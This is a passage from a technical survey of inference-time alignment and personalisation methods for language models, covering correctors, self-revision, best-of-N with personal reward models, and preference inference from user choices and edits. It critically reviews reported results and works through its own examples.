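Yang and colleagues trained correctors with 1.1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They applied each to ten served models from 2023 and 2024: eight open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4 compared the answers, before and after correction, with the dataset's reference answers. The table gives the rise in win rate in percentage points, averaged over instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness (the averages are worked examples).

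| Served model | 1.1B corrector | 7B corrector | 13B corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11.9 | 38.9 | 47.0 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 12.3 | 33.9 | 45.8 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 13.1 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.7 | 25.7 | 35.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.3 | 21.0 | 36.4 |

Larger correctors helped more, and stronger served models generally gained less. On another dataset, the 1.1B corrector lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's harmlessness by 3.8 points, the only fall among 300 results. The gains in this table probably look larger than a user would find them, because GPT-4 both supplied the preference labels the corrector learned from and scored its answers.

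MetaAligner also compared well with retraining. For Llama 2 7B chat, the 7B corrector reached average win rates of 80.8% and 49.8% on two datasets, against 63.8% and 31.4% for reinforcement learning on equally weighted rewards. Training the corrector took 243 GPU hours, against 1,892 for reinforcement learning, and the same corrector was then used on the other nine models. On Llama 2 70B chat, the 7B corrector beat the large model's attempts to refine its own answers on six of seven objectives, with about a tenth of the inference compute.

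### New objectives by description

Because objectives enter as text, a user can add one that the corrector never saw in training. Yang and colleagues tested six new objectives: specificity, factuality, readability, fairness, lack of repetition and suitable length. Using Llama 2 70B's answers to 2,700 questions, they added these one at a time to the four objectives from training. With the 7B corrector, adding an objective raised the win rate on that objective by 25.2 points for specificity, 17.5 for readability and 14.5 for factuality. With all ten objectives listed, the average gain on the new ones was 14.3 points. The 1.1B corrector improved little on most of the new objectives.

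The new objectives sometimes conflicted. Asking for fairness made the answers fairer but less readable and less factual. When Yang and colleagues asked only for better instruction-following, scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness also rose. Much of the corrector's effect may therefore be general improvement, whichever objective the user names. Specificity and factuality are also close to the training objectives. PAD beat MetaAligner in tests by Chen and colleagues on preferences less related to general quality, such as expert or elementary explanations.

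### Aligner, and when a correction does damage

MetaAligner extends *Aligner*, an earlier corrector with a single built-in standard. To train it, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected several open models' answers to 27,000 questions. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators revised the answers to follow written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and left them unchanged where they already complied. The corrector learned from 50,000 such examples, again after first training only to copy answers. Users cannot tell it what to aim for, so a different preference would need a new set of corrections and another training run.

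Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied them to answers from eleven models. For the 7B corrector, their abstract reports an average improvement of 68.9% in helpfulness, but the body of the paper gives 21.9%. The 68.9% figure matches the average improvement for empathy and reasoning in dialogue, and the 21.9% figure matches the average improvement in helpfulness on two sets of safety-related questions. Harmlessness improved by 23.8% on the same questions.

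Some corrections made the answers worse. All three correctors lowered GPT-4's truthfulness, by 0.2% to 1.2%. On one set of harmful questions, the 7B corrector reduced the helpfulness of Llama 2 70B chat by 6.6% and of Llama 2 7B chat by 5.7%. Size alone does not explain the drop, because the 2B corrector raised the 70B model's helpfulness on the same questions by 21.3%. The 2B corrector came from a different model family, Gemma, so the choice of base model may matter as much as the number of parameters.

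A corrector weaker than the served model can make good answers worse because it regenerates the whole answer. It must reproduce a good paragraph word for word to leave it unchanged, and it may wrongly change a correct step that is too hard for it. Suppose, for illustration, that it repairs half of all faulty answers and spoils 4% of sound ones. Out of 100 answers, it repairs 15 and spoils about 3 if the served model is right 70% of the time, but repairs 2.5 and spoils 3.8 if the served model is right 95% of the time. The corrector does net harm once the served model is right more than about 93% of the time. All the served models in these two papers are several generations old, so the reported gains are a poor guide to how a small corrector would affect a current model's answers.

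Ji and colleagues compared their 7B corrector with prompting models to criticise and revise their own answers. Self-correction raised GPT-4's helpfulness by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for the corrector, but the corrector improved harmlessness more. For a weak 7B model, the corrector improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more than self-correction did.

It may be safer to let a small model change an answer's style than its facts. The small model can probably shorten a reply or remove jargon without understanding all of it, but it can still drop an important condition. A program can limit the harm by using a reward model to choose between the original and the rewrite. *Stream Aligner* (2025) instead reduces the amount of rewriting. It checks each sentence as it appears, copies it if it is sound and rewrites it if not, and the served model continues from the corrected text. The served model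 then writes more of the answer itself, but it must be able to continue a partly written answer, which some commercial interfaces do not allow.

### A model that revises its own drafts

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, have the served model do the rewriting, which removes the weaker writer. A reward model decides which drafts are good, and the served model works out why:

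1. The served model writes five answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The served model reads the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and writes a criticism that explains the difference.
3. It turns the criticism into instructions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers that follow the instructions, and the reward model scores these too.
5. The program picks the best and worst of all the answers so far and repeats steps 2 to 4.
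6. After two rounds, it returns the highest-scoring answer of the fifteen.

Li and colleagues call the criticism a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", after the quantities used in training. These terms are analogies, since the method doesn't calculate derivatives. The reward model is the only trained auxiliary model, and it takes only text as input.

The tests used two Llama 3.1 70B models from 2024, one with preference training and one without. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns are win rates against a fixed opponent, and the last column is the share of maths problems solved.

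| | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| The same model, revising | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Meta's preference-trained version | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| The same model, revising | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |

Revision brought the model without preference training past Meta's version on three of the four measures. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 23.7 points but its length-corrected win rate rose by only 5.2, so much of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. Length cannot explain the improvement in maths in the same way, because maths answers are right or wrong.

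Revising also beat plain selection. GPT-4 preferred the revised answer to the best of 30 ordinary answers in 65.2% of comparisons, and to the best of 60 in 57.5%, although the revising model wrote only 15 answers and some criticism. A version that revised the best draft without a rejected one for comparison improved less, which suggests that the contrast between good and bad drafts helps.

The served model has to be good enough to use the criticism. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average reward of the drafts fell from round to round. The program keeps every draft and returns the one with the highest reward, so the extra rounds would waste computation but would not make the returned answer score lower than the best of the first five drafts.

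Li and colleagues estimate that revision takes 9.3 petaFLOPs per question (a petaFLOP here is a million billion arithmetic operations), compared with 72,840 for preference-training the 70B model once. Revision therefore uses as much compute as training after about 7,800 questions (worked example). One person who asks 20 questions a day would take 13 months to reach that number, so revision takes much less compute than training a model for that person. A company with one standard for all its customers could pass 7,800 questions within minutes and would do better to train.

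These experiments used general reward models. Personalising the method would require either replacing the reward model with one that reflects a particular user's preferences or adding those preferences to the prompt used to generate criticism.

### Selecting with a personal reward model

Best-of-N selects one of N finished answers without rewriting it, and a personal reward model can make the choice for a particular user. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) studied how the result improves with N.

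They began with a perfect judge. Suppose the true quality of the answers has mean μ and spread σ, and that extreme values are no more common than in a bell curve. The exponential of the largest of N values is at most the sum of all N exponentials. This gives, for any positive number λ,

exp(λ · average of (best − μ)) ≤ N · exp(λ²σ² / 2)

Taking logarithms and choosing the λ that gives the tightest bound shows that the best answer's average quality is at most μ + σ · √(2 ln N).

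A real reward model only partly agrees with the user. Let ρ be the correlation between its scores and true quality. If the relationship is a straight line, an answer that scores two spreads above average is really 2ρ spreads above average. Zhang and He therefore estimate

quality ≈ μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N)

where c is a constant. Selection achieves nothing if ρ is zero, and makes answers worse as N grows if ρ is negative. It also needs answers that differ from one another, since a small σ leaves little to choose between.

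Returns diminish quickly, since going from 5 answers to 30 multiplies the gain by only √(ln 30)/√(ln 5), or 1.45. But the formula is an upper limit used as an estimate, and the limit is loose when N is small. For an exact bell curve, the best of 5 is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 30 is 2.04 above, a ratio of 1.76 (worked example). Doubling the gain from five answers would take 625 answers according to the formula, but only about 60 with a bell curve.

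### Two ways in which selection fails

Zhang and He tested selection on five writing tasks: news headlines, titles of scholarly papers, abstracts, product reviews and posts on a given topic. Qwen3-4B used examples of a user's earlier writing to produce 30 candidates for each new piece. Zhang and He scored every candidate by its word overlap with what the user actually wrote, and trained reward models with 1.5 billion parameters to predict that score. All users shared one reward model, and each of the others was trained on a single user's data.

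The shared model did no better than random choice on scholarly titles. For 46% of the queries, its scores correlated negatively with the true ones, so in those cases it tended to rank the worse candidates first. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, but random scores would also correlate negatively for about half the queries. On titles, the figure suggests a lack of information about the candidates more than a consistent bias.

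Personal models had the opposite weakness. On product reviews, their average correlation was slightly higher than the shared model's (0.43 against 0.40), but they chose worse reviews. For five of the 20 users, the correlation was below 0.1. The candidates for such users tend to have similar scores, and a model trained to minimise squared error can end up predicting nearly the same score every time.

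The scaling formula can include both failures. Let α be the share of users whose model gives no useful signal, and β the share of the remaining queries with a negative correlation. The effective correlation is then

(1 − α) · [(1 − β) · ρ₊ − β · |ρ₋|]

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on the queries ranked the right and the wrong way round. With β at 0.46 and both correlations 0.4 in size, the bracket is only 0.03 (worked example), which explains why taking more samples did not help. Zhang and He report that these quantities predict the scores they observed with average errors of 1.7% to 4.4%, depending on the reward model. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of each score is the starting value μ. With one way of prompting the generator, selection raised the score for abstracts from 0.406 to 0.441, so a 3% error would be more than a third of the gain.

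### A reward model that also predicts its own error

Their remedy is a personal reward model with two outputs, a predicted score m and a variance v that represents its uncertainty. For a candidate with true score s, the main training loss is

½ log v + (s − m)² / (2v)

The effect of an example on m is proportional to (m − s)/v, so examples with a large v, which the model cannot predict well, count for less. The first term of the loss stops the model from making v large for every example. A second loss trains the model to rank the best candidates correctly. The model uses only m to choose an answer.

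Averaged over the five tasks, the share of users without a useful signal fell from 15% to zero, and the share of queries ranked the wrong way round fell from 25% to 6%. Zhang and He also explain mathematically how the loss could produce these improvements, but they don't prove that it will, so the measurements are better evidence. The table shows word overlap with the user's own text for the best of 30 candidates, when the generator had both a description of the user's style and examples of their writing.

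| | Random choice | Shared model | Ordinary personal model | Personal model with uncertainty | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.376 | 0.316 | 0.460 | 0.531 | 0.594 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.600 | 0.647 | 0.689 |
| Abstracts | 0.406 | 0.411 | 0.418 | 0.441 | 0.456 |
| Topic posts | 0.245 | 0.242 | 0.262 | 0.286 | 0.303 |
| Product reviews | 0.259 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.337 | 0.352 |

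Across tasks and ways of prompting the generator, the new model closed between 51% and 84% of the gap between random and perfect choice. With five to ten candidates, it also overtook a generator fine-tuned for each user on three of the five tasks. On headlines, the shared model did clearly worse than random choice, so the reversal there was not just noise.

The method needs a lot of writing from each person. Zhang and He chose the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories for each task, and acknowledge that they did not study new users.

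### Word overlap as a stand-in for preference

These experiments use ROUGE, a measure of how many words and word sequences two texts share, for both the training scores and the results. A headline the user would have liked scores badly if it uses different words from the reference. A person's past writing is also an imperfect guide to what they would like to read.

Zhang and He repeated the main test with a measure that compares meanings instead of words. The new model still scored highest, at 0.392, compared with 0.372 for random choice and 0.348 for the shared model, but the improvement was only about 6%.

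Language models used as judges gave more troubling results. A GPT-class model that had seen the user's history gave scores that correlated with ROUGE at just 0.10. It ranked the user's real headline 12.7th out of 30 on average, where guessing would give 15.5th. A 4B model that compared headlines in pairs agreed with ROUGE 49.9% of the time. Zhang and He conclude that general models cannot recognise a user's style from a limited history. But ROUGE measures word overlap, which may mostly reflect the facts and names a headline mentions. If so, there is little reason to expect a judge of style to agree with it. Asking the users themselves would help settle the question.

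### Cheaper ranking

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that, in best-of-N, scoring the candidates with an 8B reward model takes about as much computation as writing them. Their alternative, from September 2026, uses the served model to understand the text and a small network of 1 to 30 million parameters to score it. The served model has already read the query, the user's profile and each candidate, so the network takes that model's final-layer activations at the last token of each and returns one score.

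One ranker serves all the users in a dataset because its input includes the user's profile. To train it, Ma and colleagues sampled 64 candidates for each prompt and scored them by word overlap with the user's own text. They then standardised the scores within each set of 64, so the ranker learned which candidate was best for a prompt rather than which prompts were easy. This may be one reason their shared ranker worked when Zhang and He's shared reward model did not.

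The ranker was tested with Qwen2.5-7B on nine datasets of short texts, long answers and explanations of recommendations. Four general reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters achieved at most 23% of the gain available from perfect selection among 64 candidates, and less than 12% on eight of the datasets. The small ranker beat all four on every dataset. An 8B reward model fine-tuned for each dataset did better still, but the largest version of the ranker achieved 45% to 94% of that model's gain and scored about ten thousand times faster.

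Ma and colleagues also scored the ranker's choices with BLEU, another measure of word overlap, to check that the ranker had not just overfitted to ROUGE. The same candidate scores highest on both measures in only 12% to 37% of cases, yet the ranker still came first on all nine datasets. This makes overfitting to ROUGE less likely, but both measures give higher scores to answers that use the same words as the user.

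The ranker gives up the main advantage of working on finished answers, which is independence from the model that wrote them. It needs the served model's activations, which closed models don't expose, and a different served model would need a newly trained ranker. The ranker can also steer a single answer as the model writes it, by adjusting the logits wherever the next token is uncertain. On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing the best of two to four answers, while generating only one.

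### When more candidates make the answer worse

The scaling rule assumes that a reward model is equally accurate for ordinary and exceptional answers. But best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, and a very high score may be an error by the reward model. For example, suppose the model gives its highest scores to the 1% of answers that flatter the user, although the user dislikes flattery. The chance of selecting a flattering answer is then 5% with five candidates, 26% with 30 and 63% with 100. When the score keeps rising while true quality falls, this is called reward over-optimisation.

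Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, worked out when best-of-N is nevertheless the right method. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the user prefers the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the served model. Let ε be the share of pairs of ordinary answers that the reward model ranks wrongly. Ignoring constants, best-of-N falls short of any chosen target policy by at most

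N · ε · log(1/ε) + (the part of the target policy that N samples cannot reproduce)

The first term grows with N because selection can make any answer up to N times more likely, including the misjudged ones. The second shrinks as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to include the kind of answer the target policy would give. A well-chosen N balances the two. Sriraman and Block proved that, up to a logarithmic factor, no method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a better win rate.

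Choosing N well requires some idea of ε, so they also offer a version that is safe at large N. It samples N answers and returns one at random from the top N/M by score. With M = 10 and 1,000 samples, it picks from the best 100. In the flattery example, about ten of those would be flattering, so the chance of getting one stays near 10% however many answers it samples. M now controls how much the method relies on the reward model, and extra samples only make the cut-off more precise. Someone still has to choose M, since a large value brings back over-optimisation and a small one gives up some of the benefit of selection.

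An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues found best-of-N inferior to a more complicated method that penalises unlikely answers. They measured the average true reward, whereas Sriraman and Block measure the win rate and show that the complicated method can then do far worse than theirs. The choice of measure matters most for rare, dangerous answers, which count as one loss in a win rate, just as slightly dull answers do, but can lower the average reward much more. The win rate is a reasonable goal for choosing between harmless drafts of a birthday message, but the average reward or a minimum standard of safety would be a better guide for medical advice.

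A personal reward model usually has far less data than a shared one, so it is likely to misjudge more pairs. It should therefore have less influence, which means using fewer candidates with plain best-of-N or a smaller M with the random pick.

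## Inferring preferences from what a user does

The methods described so far start from a preference that somebody has expressed in words, as weights or through a reward model. Many users cannot describe their tastes precisely, or never think to try. A program can instead infer a preference from the user's behaviour and pass it to one of those methods.

### Four kinds of evidence

A stated preference is the most direct evidence of what a user wants, and it is available before the user has any history. But it covers only what the user notices and remembers to mention. In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well such statements predict choices, using PRISM, a dataset in which people introduced themselves and then chose between models' answers. Given the introductions, GPT-4 Turbo predicted the choices correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People may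 describe themselves badly, but a short introduction also leaves out most of what matters for a particular question, so the result does not show that stated preferences are wrong.

A choice between two answers shows which one the user preferred, but not why. If the chosen answer is shorter, friendlier and more accurate than the other, any of these differences could be the reason. The user can also choose only from what the system offers, so they may be picking the better of two poor answers.

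An edit shows exactly what the user changed. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that it supplies three signals: a comparison in which the edited version wins, a sample of the text the user wanted, and a measure of how much they had to change. Users have a reason to edit carefully because they need the result. But they may stop once the text is good enough, and some edits, such as correcting a date or a name, have nothing to do with taste. Users may also leave an answer unedited because it is perfect or because they are in a hurry.

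A user's past writing takes no extra effort to collect. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) trains a small adapter on each user's data and uses the resulting change in the model as a reward when generating text. This raised word overlap with the user's own text by an average of 10.57% over five tasks. However, people may not want answers in the style they write in. A lawyer who writes formal contracts may want plain, friendly answers. A user's history may also show some traits and not others. In *CoPersona*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe someone whose history shows a liking for science fiction but contains nothing about their critical writing style. They argue that a program should treat such a trait as unobserved rather than absent.

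### Drift: from choices to attribute weights

Drift turns a few dozen of a user's choices into weights on a list of attributes, such as "concise", "emotional" and "formal". It scores each attribute with the contrast signal, comparing an ordinary system prompt ("You are an AI assistant") with one that adds the attribute ("You are an emotional AI assistant").

For each pair of answers, a small language model calculates the contrast of the chosen answer and of the rejected one. The difference for attribute i is

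dᵢ = contrastᵢ(chosen answer) − contrastᵢ(rejected answer)

A positive difference means that the chosen answer fits the attribute better. Drift adds up the differences over all the user's choices to get a total Sᵢ for each attribute, then scales the totals so that the list of weights has a length of 1:

pᵢ = Sᵢ / √(S₁² + S₂² + …)

As a worked example, suppose a user makes three choices, and the differences for concision and emotion are (2, −0.5), (1, 0.5) and (0, −2). The totals are 3 and −2. Dividing both by √13 gives weights of 0.83 and −0.55, so the user seems to like concise answers and dislike emotional ones.

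To write an answer, Drift adds the weighted signals to the served model's logits at every token:

new logits = served model's logits + (1/β) · Σ pᵢ · (small model's logits with attribute i − small model's logits with the ordinary prompt)

The method needs no training, either across users or for one user, and it handles a new choice by adding it to the totals. But the served model and the small model must share a vocabulary. Kim and colleagues score 41 candidate attributes and guide the text with the seven that have the largest weights, positive or negative. The small model then makes eight predictions per token, one for each of the seven attributes and one for the ordinary prompt. With a 1B small model and an 8B served model, these predictions roughly double the computation (worked example).

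### Why one long answer can dominate

Kim and colleagues derive this rule from the Bradley-Terry formula. For a single pair, the weights that make the user's choice most probable also make the weighted difference largest, because the predicted probability always rises with that difference. This equivalence does not hold for several pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit maximises the product of the predicted probabilities, so once it predicts a choice with near certainty, a larger difference for that pair barely increases the product, whereas Drift counts every difference in full.

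As a worked example, suppose the last of the three pairs is four times as strong, (0, −8) instead of (0, −2). The table compares Drift's weights for concision and emotion with those from a Bradley-Terry fit restricted to the same length.

| Last pair | Drift | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −2) | (0.83, −0.55) | (0.84, −0.54) |
| (0, −8) | (0.35, −0.94) | (0.92, −0.39) |

The two methods nearly agree in the first case. In the second, the strong pair leads Drift to give emotion the largest weight, and its weights now predict the wrong answer for the second pair. The Bradley-Terry fit instead reduces the weight on emotion. Even a small weight there is enough to explain the last choice, which leaves more of the weight vector's limited length to explain the other two.

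A contrast can be large just because the answers are long, since it is a sum over tokens. If two answers differ by an average of 0.02 per token, the contrast is 2 after 100 tokens and 8 after 400. If a user compares one pair of long essays and many pairs of short replies, the essay comparison could therefore largely determine the user's inferred weights. Dividing each contrast by the number of tokens would reduce this effect.

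Scaling the weights to a fixed length also hides how consistent the user was. If two choices give differences of (2, −1) and (−1.9, 0.9), they almost cancel, leaving totals of 0.1 and −0.1. Drift scales these up to 0.71 and −0.71, so it steers the text as strongly as it would for someone who had made the same choice a hundred times (worked example).

Kim and colleagues report that logistic regression was less stable than their rule when data was scarce. But their regression labelled each chosen answer 1 and each rejected answer 0, as if answers were good or bad in themselves. A Bradley-Terry fit uses only the difference within each pair, so their comparison does not show whether their rule is better than a Bradley-Terry fit.

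### What Drift's tests found

Most of the evidence comes from simulated people. Kim and colleagues wrote ten personas, such as a seasoned consultant in construction and engineering, and had GPT-4 Turbo score answers as each persona would. This produced about 7,600 examples per persona on average. With 50 of these examples, Drift predicted a persona's choices better than a small reward model trained on 500.

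They also tested the methods on six real people from PRISM, chosen because each had supplied more than 50 comparisons. With 40 examples per person, the trained reward models did little better than guessing, while Drift still made useful predictions. For one of the six, Drift reached about 70% accuracy with 50 examples. Using fewer attributes reduced accuracy slightly more for these people than for the personas. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because real preferences are more complex. That is plausible, since a persona that starts as a written description should be easy to express as a list of attributes.

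The tests of whole answers used only the personas, with 100 examples each. Answers guided by Drift beat the served model's ordinary answers in 61% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the model and the judge. Direct preference training on the same examples won 51% to 53%, reinforcement learning 45% to 48%, and choosing the best of ten answers 52% to 54%. For the real users, only a few sample answers are available, because the people who made the original choices were not available to judge new text.

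The preprint reports that Drift significantly outperforms standard preference training, but Kim and colleagues' November 2025 abstract says only that performance is comparable. The weaker claim is safer to rely on. Standard training did badly in these tests because it had only 100 examples to learn from. According to the preprint, standard training may overtake Drift when a user supplies much more data.

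### Learning from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, store what they infer as text instead of numbers. They call the general approach PRELUDE and their particular method CIPHER. For each new writing task, CIPHER works as follows:

1. It finds the most similar earlier tasks and retrieves the preference it stored for each.
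2. The language model combines these into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. The model writes the text with that description in its prompt, and the user edits the result.
4. If the user changed little, CIPHER stores the same description with the new task. Otherwise the model reads both versions and writes a new description that explains the edits.

CIPHER does not generate an explanation for a light edit, because a model given two nearly identical texts tends to infer that the user has no preference, when the original text already satisfied that preference. It trains nothing across users. For each user, it only builds a list of preference descriptions, which that user can read and correct.

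In the main test, GPT-4 played both the assistant and the user over 200 tasks. The simulated user's preferences depended on the document's source. For example, summaries of news articles had to suit young children, while summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be in bullet points. The assistant had no access to these rules or the name of the source. The table shows the total number of tokens that the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

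| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, learned from the first tasks | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, updated after each task | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, combining five stored preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| Told the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

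On summaries, CIPHER closed about 37% of the gap between learning nothing and knowing the user's true preference, and on emails 72% (worked example). Learning a single preference for all summaries was worse than learning none. If the model learns from news articles to write like a children's story and then uses that style for a Wikipedia page, the user has more to undo than if it had written in its default style.

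The tests with people were small. Seven judges compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best rival method's in 73% of cases. Three other people edited 20 summaries. They made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's text as to text from a model that was given the true preference. But they were following preferences the researchers had assigned, so the test did not show whether CIPHER can infer a person's own taste.

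An edit can also be used to train a reward model or the language model itself, if we treat the edited version as preferred to the original. For these comparisons to follow the Bradley-Terry formula, Misra and colleagues require a condition on how users edit. For any two versions of a text, the chance that a user would change the first into the second, divided by the chance of the reverse, must equal the second version's probability under the ideal policy divided by the first's. Real editors may not behave this way. Someone who only deletes would turn a long text into a short one but never the reverse, even if they had no objection to the deleted paragraphs. Misra and colleagues then fine-tune the model, which the methods in this family avoid.

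### Placing one user among many

Drift and CIPHER learn about each user from scratch. Other methods first learn from many users how preferences usually differ, so they have only a few numbers to estimate for each new user.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) is an early example. An encoder network condenses a user's past comparisons into a short list of numbers, which a reward model uses to predict how much the user would like a given answer. Both models are trained across users, so a new user's comparisons can be encoded without further training. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that the lists can stop carrying information about the person when each user supplies few comparisons.

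Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, borrow a simpler idea from recommender systems. Imagine a huge table with a row for each user and a column for each possible answer, where each cell holds that user's reward. If tastes vary in only a few ways, every row is a mixture of the same few basic rows. There are far too many possible answers to store the table, so a neural network calculates the base rewards for any answer. Training on many users fits the network and each user's mixing weights together. A new user keeps the same base rewards and needs only a set of weights, which minimise

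Σ log(1 + exp(−w · (base rewards of chosen answer − base rewards of rejected answer)))

LoRe fits a user's weights on the base rewards with a Bradley-Terry model, a step that Drift replaces with a sum. LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. If one base reward increases with answer length, LoRe can give it zero weight for a user who dislikes long answers, but it needs another base reward that favours brevity to represent that dislike.

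PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, allows weights of either sign. It also starts from comparisons by many users. It finds a rough first solution with a standard matrix technique, then fits the weights and base rewards together, because training from a random start gave unstable results. The base rewards it learns need not match any quality with a name. Doubling one base reward and halving everyone's weight on it changes no prediction, and the base rewards can be mixed in more complicated ways with the same result if the weights are adjusted to compensate. A user can read Drift's weights and object to them, but may have no way to interpret a weight of 0.6 on PReF's third base reward.

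A short list of numbers can also adjust the model's own weights. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and an adapter across users, and each user's list then strengthens or weakens parts of the adapter. This changes the served model, but one of the paper's preliminary tests used an unmodified model. People wrote a description of a user's preference from that user's past interactions, and adding it to the prompt substantially improved the model's answers. The model could therefore already follow the preference once somebody had identified it.

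CoPersona fills gaps in a user's history with information from similar users. It sorts each history into facets, such as tone and values, and records how well the evidence supports each one. If a user's history says nothing about tone, it finds people who resemble them in the better-documented facets and uses what is known about those people's tone preferences. This helps only if the facets are related. People who share a taste for science fiction may well prefer different tones.

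### How sure is the estimate?

Researchers often have few comparisons per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which develops a reward model that adapts to new users, uses data from 1,287 PRISM users with an average of six dialogues each. Its other dataset has about 3,750 labelled pairs per user, but only 40 users. With six dialogues, many different sets of weights fit the data almost equally well, and a single best estimate doesn't show this uncertainty.

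*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization*, from April 2026, therefore represents each user as a bell curve instead of a point. An encoder turns every comparison into an estimate m of the user's position, with a variance v that is larger when the comparison is less informative. The estimates combine as

variance = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + …)

mean = variance · (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂ + …)

The program then weights each base reward by how close its curve is to the user's. The base rewards, their curves and the final step of the encoder are trained across users. A new user's curve comes from one pass through the encoder. In the paper's tests on three datasets, the method predicted choices more accurately than variational preference learning, LoRe and PReF.

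The method's uncertainty estimate reflects a lack of data better than it reflects conflict in the data. In a worked example, two comparisons that put a user at +2 and −2, each with a variance of 1, combine to a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Two comparisons that both put the user at 0, also with variances of 1, give the same result. Yet in the paper's opening example, a user whose choices spread across several styles should count as more uncertain than one with a consistent style.

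Some of the conflict reappears in training, because a user's reward can be a weighted mix of several base rewards, which may disagree about an answer. Suppose two base rewards have equal weight, and one scores the first of two answers 3 points higher than the second while the other scores it 1 point lower. The average difference of 1 would normally mean a 73% chance that the user prefers the first answer, but the training formula lowers this to 65% because the base rewards disagree (worked example). After training, however, the program ranks answers by the plain weighted sum.

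### Choosing what to ask

If a system can ask the user to compare two answers, it can choose a pair that will teach it something. PReF asks about the pair whose outcome it can predict least reliably. Let d be the list of differences between the two answers' base rewards. The uncertainty is

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

The sum covers the questions already asked, p is the predicted probability of the user's choice, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. H grows in the directions that past questions have tested, so uncertainty shrinks there.

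As a worked example, suppose there are two base rewards and λ is 1. The user has answered four questions, each comparing two responses that differed by 1 on the first base reward and not at all on the second, and was almost equally likely to choose either one. Each question adds about 0.25 to H in the first direction, so H is about 2 in that direction and still 1 in the second. The uncertainty about another pair that differs by 1 on only the first base reward is about √(1/2), or 0.71, while for a pair that differs by 1 on only the second it is 1. The next question should therefore compare responses that differ on the second base reward.

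With simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues needed five answers from each user to make the personal reward model better than a standard one. Real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. That comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have done if the same people had written down what they wanted.

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) learns a user's preferences by asking them to compare answers, with no earlier training across users. It starts with an untrained reward network for that user and answers each of their requests twice. The first answer is generated much as in ARGS, using the network's current reward estimates multiplied by a weight ω. The second adds a bonus for tokens where the network's reward estimate is uncertain. The user picks one of the two, and the program retrains the network on all their choices so far, while the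 language model stays fixed. The comparisons use the user's own requests, so each one also gives them an answer to something they asked, whereas PReF's comparisons use prompts that the system supplies.

T-POP adds the reward to the probability itself, not to its logarithm, so it does not approximate the tilted distribution. As a worked example, when ω is 1, a token with probability 0.01 overtakes one with probability 0.9 if its reward is 0.9 higher. Under the tilt with β = 1, its reward would have to be 4.5 higher. This sensitivity to reward may be why results were best with ω at about 1 and got worse at 2 and 5.

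Qu and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o simulated users who wanted answers that were creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. Scores rose sharply over the first 20 questions and peaked after 40 to 60. On average, scores were 14.7% higher than Amulet's, although the two methods were almost equal on Llama 3.1 8B.

All four preferences are single words that a user could easily type. When GPT-4o judged which answers fitted the preference better, T-POP beat the unguided model 94.2% of the time on average. Putting the preference in the prompt, without asking any questions, beat it 88.6% of the time (these averages are worked examples). For conciseness, both methods scored 87.9%. Questions would be more useful to someone who cannot name what they like, but these tests did not include such users.

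A further doubt comes from a test in which Qu and colleagues reversed some of the simulated user's choices. T-POP's final score was 0.656 with no reversals, 0.649 with 30% of the choices reversed and 0.610 with 50% reversed, compared with 0.451 for an untrained network. Qu and colleagues present this as robustness to noise, but when half the choices are reversed at random, they carry almost no information about what the user wants. T-POP still kept 78% of its gain over the untrained network (0.159 of 0.205), so much of the gain in that test must have come from something else.

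The table sets out what each method learns from many users and what it works out for one.

| Method | Evidence | Trained across users | Fitted for one user |
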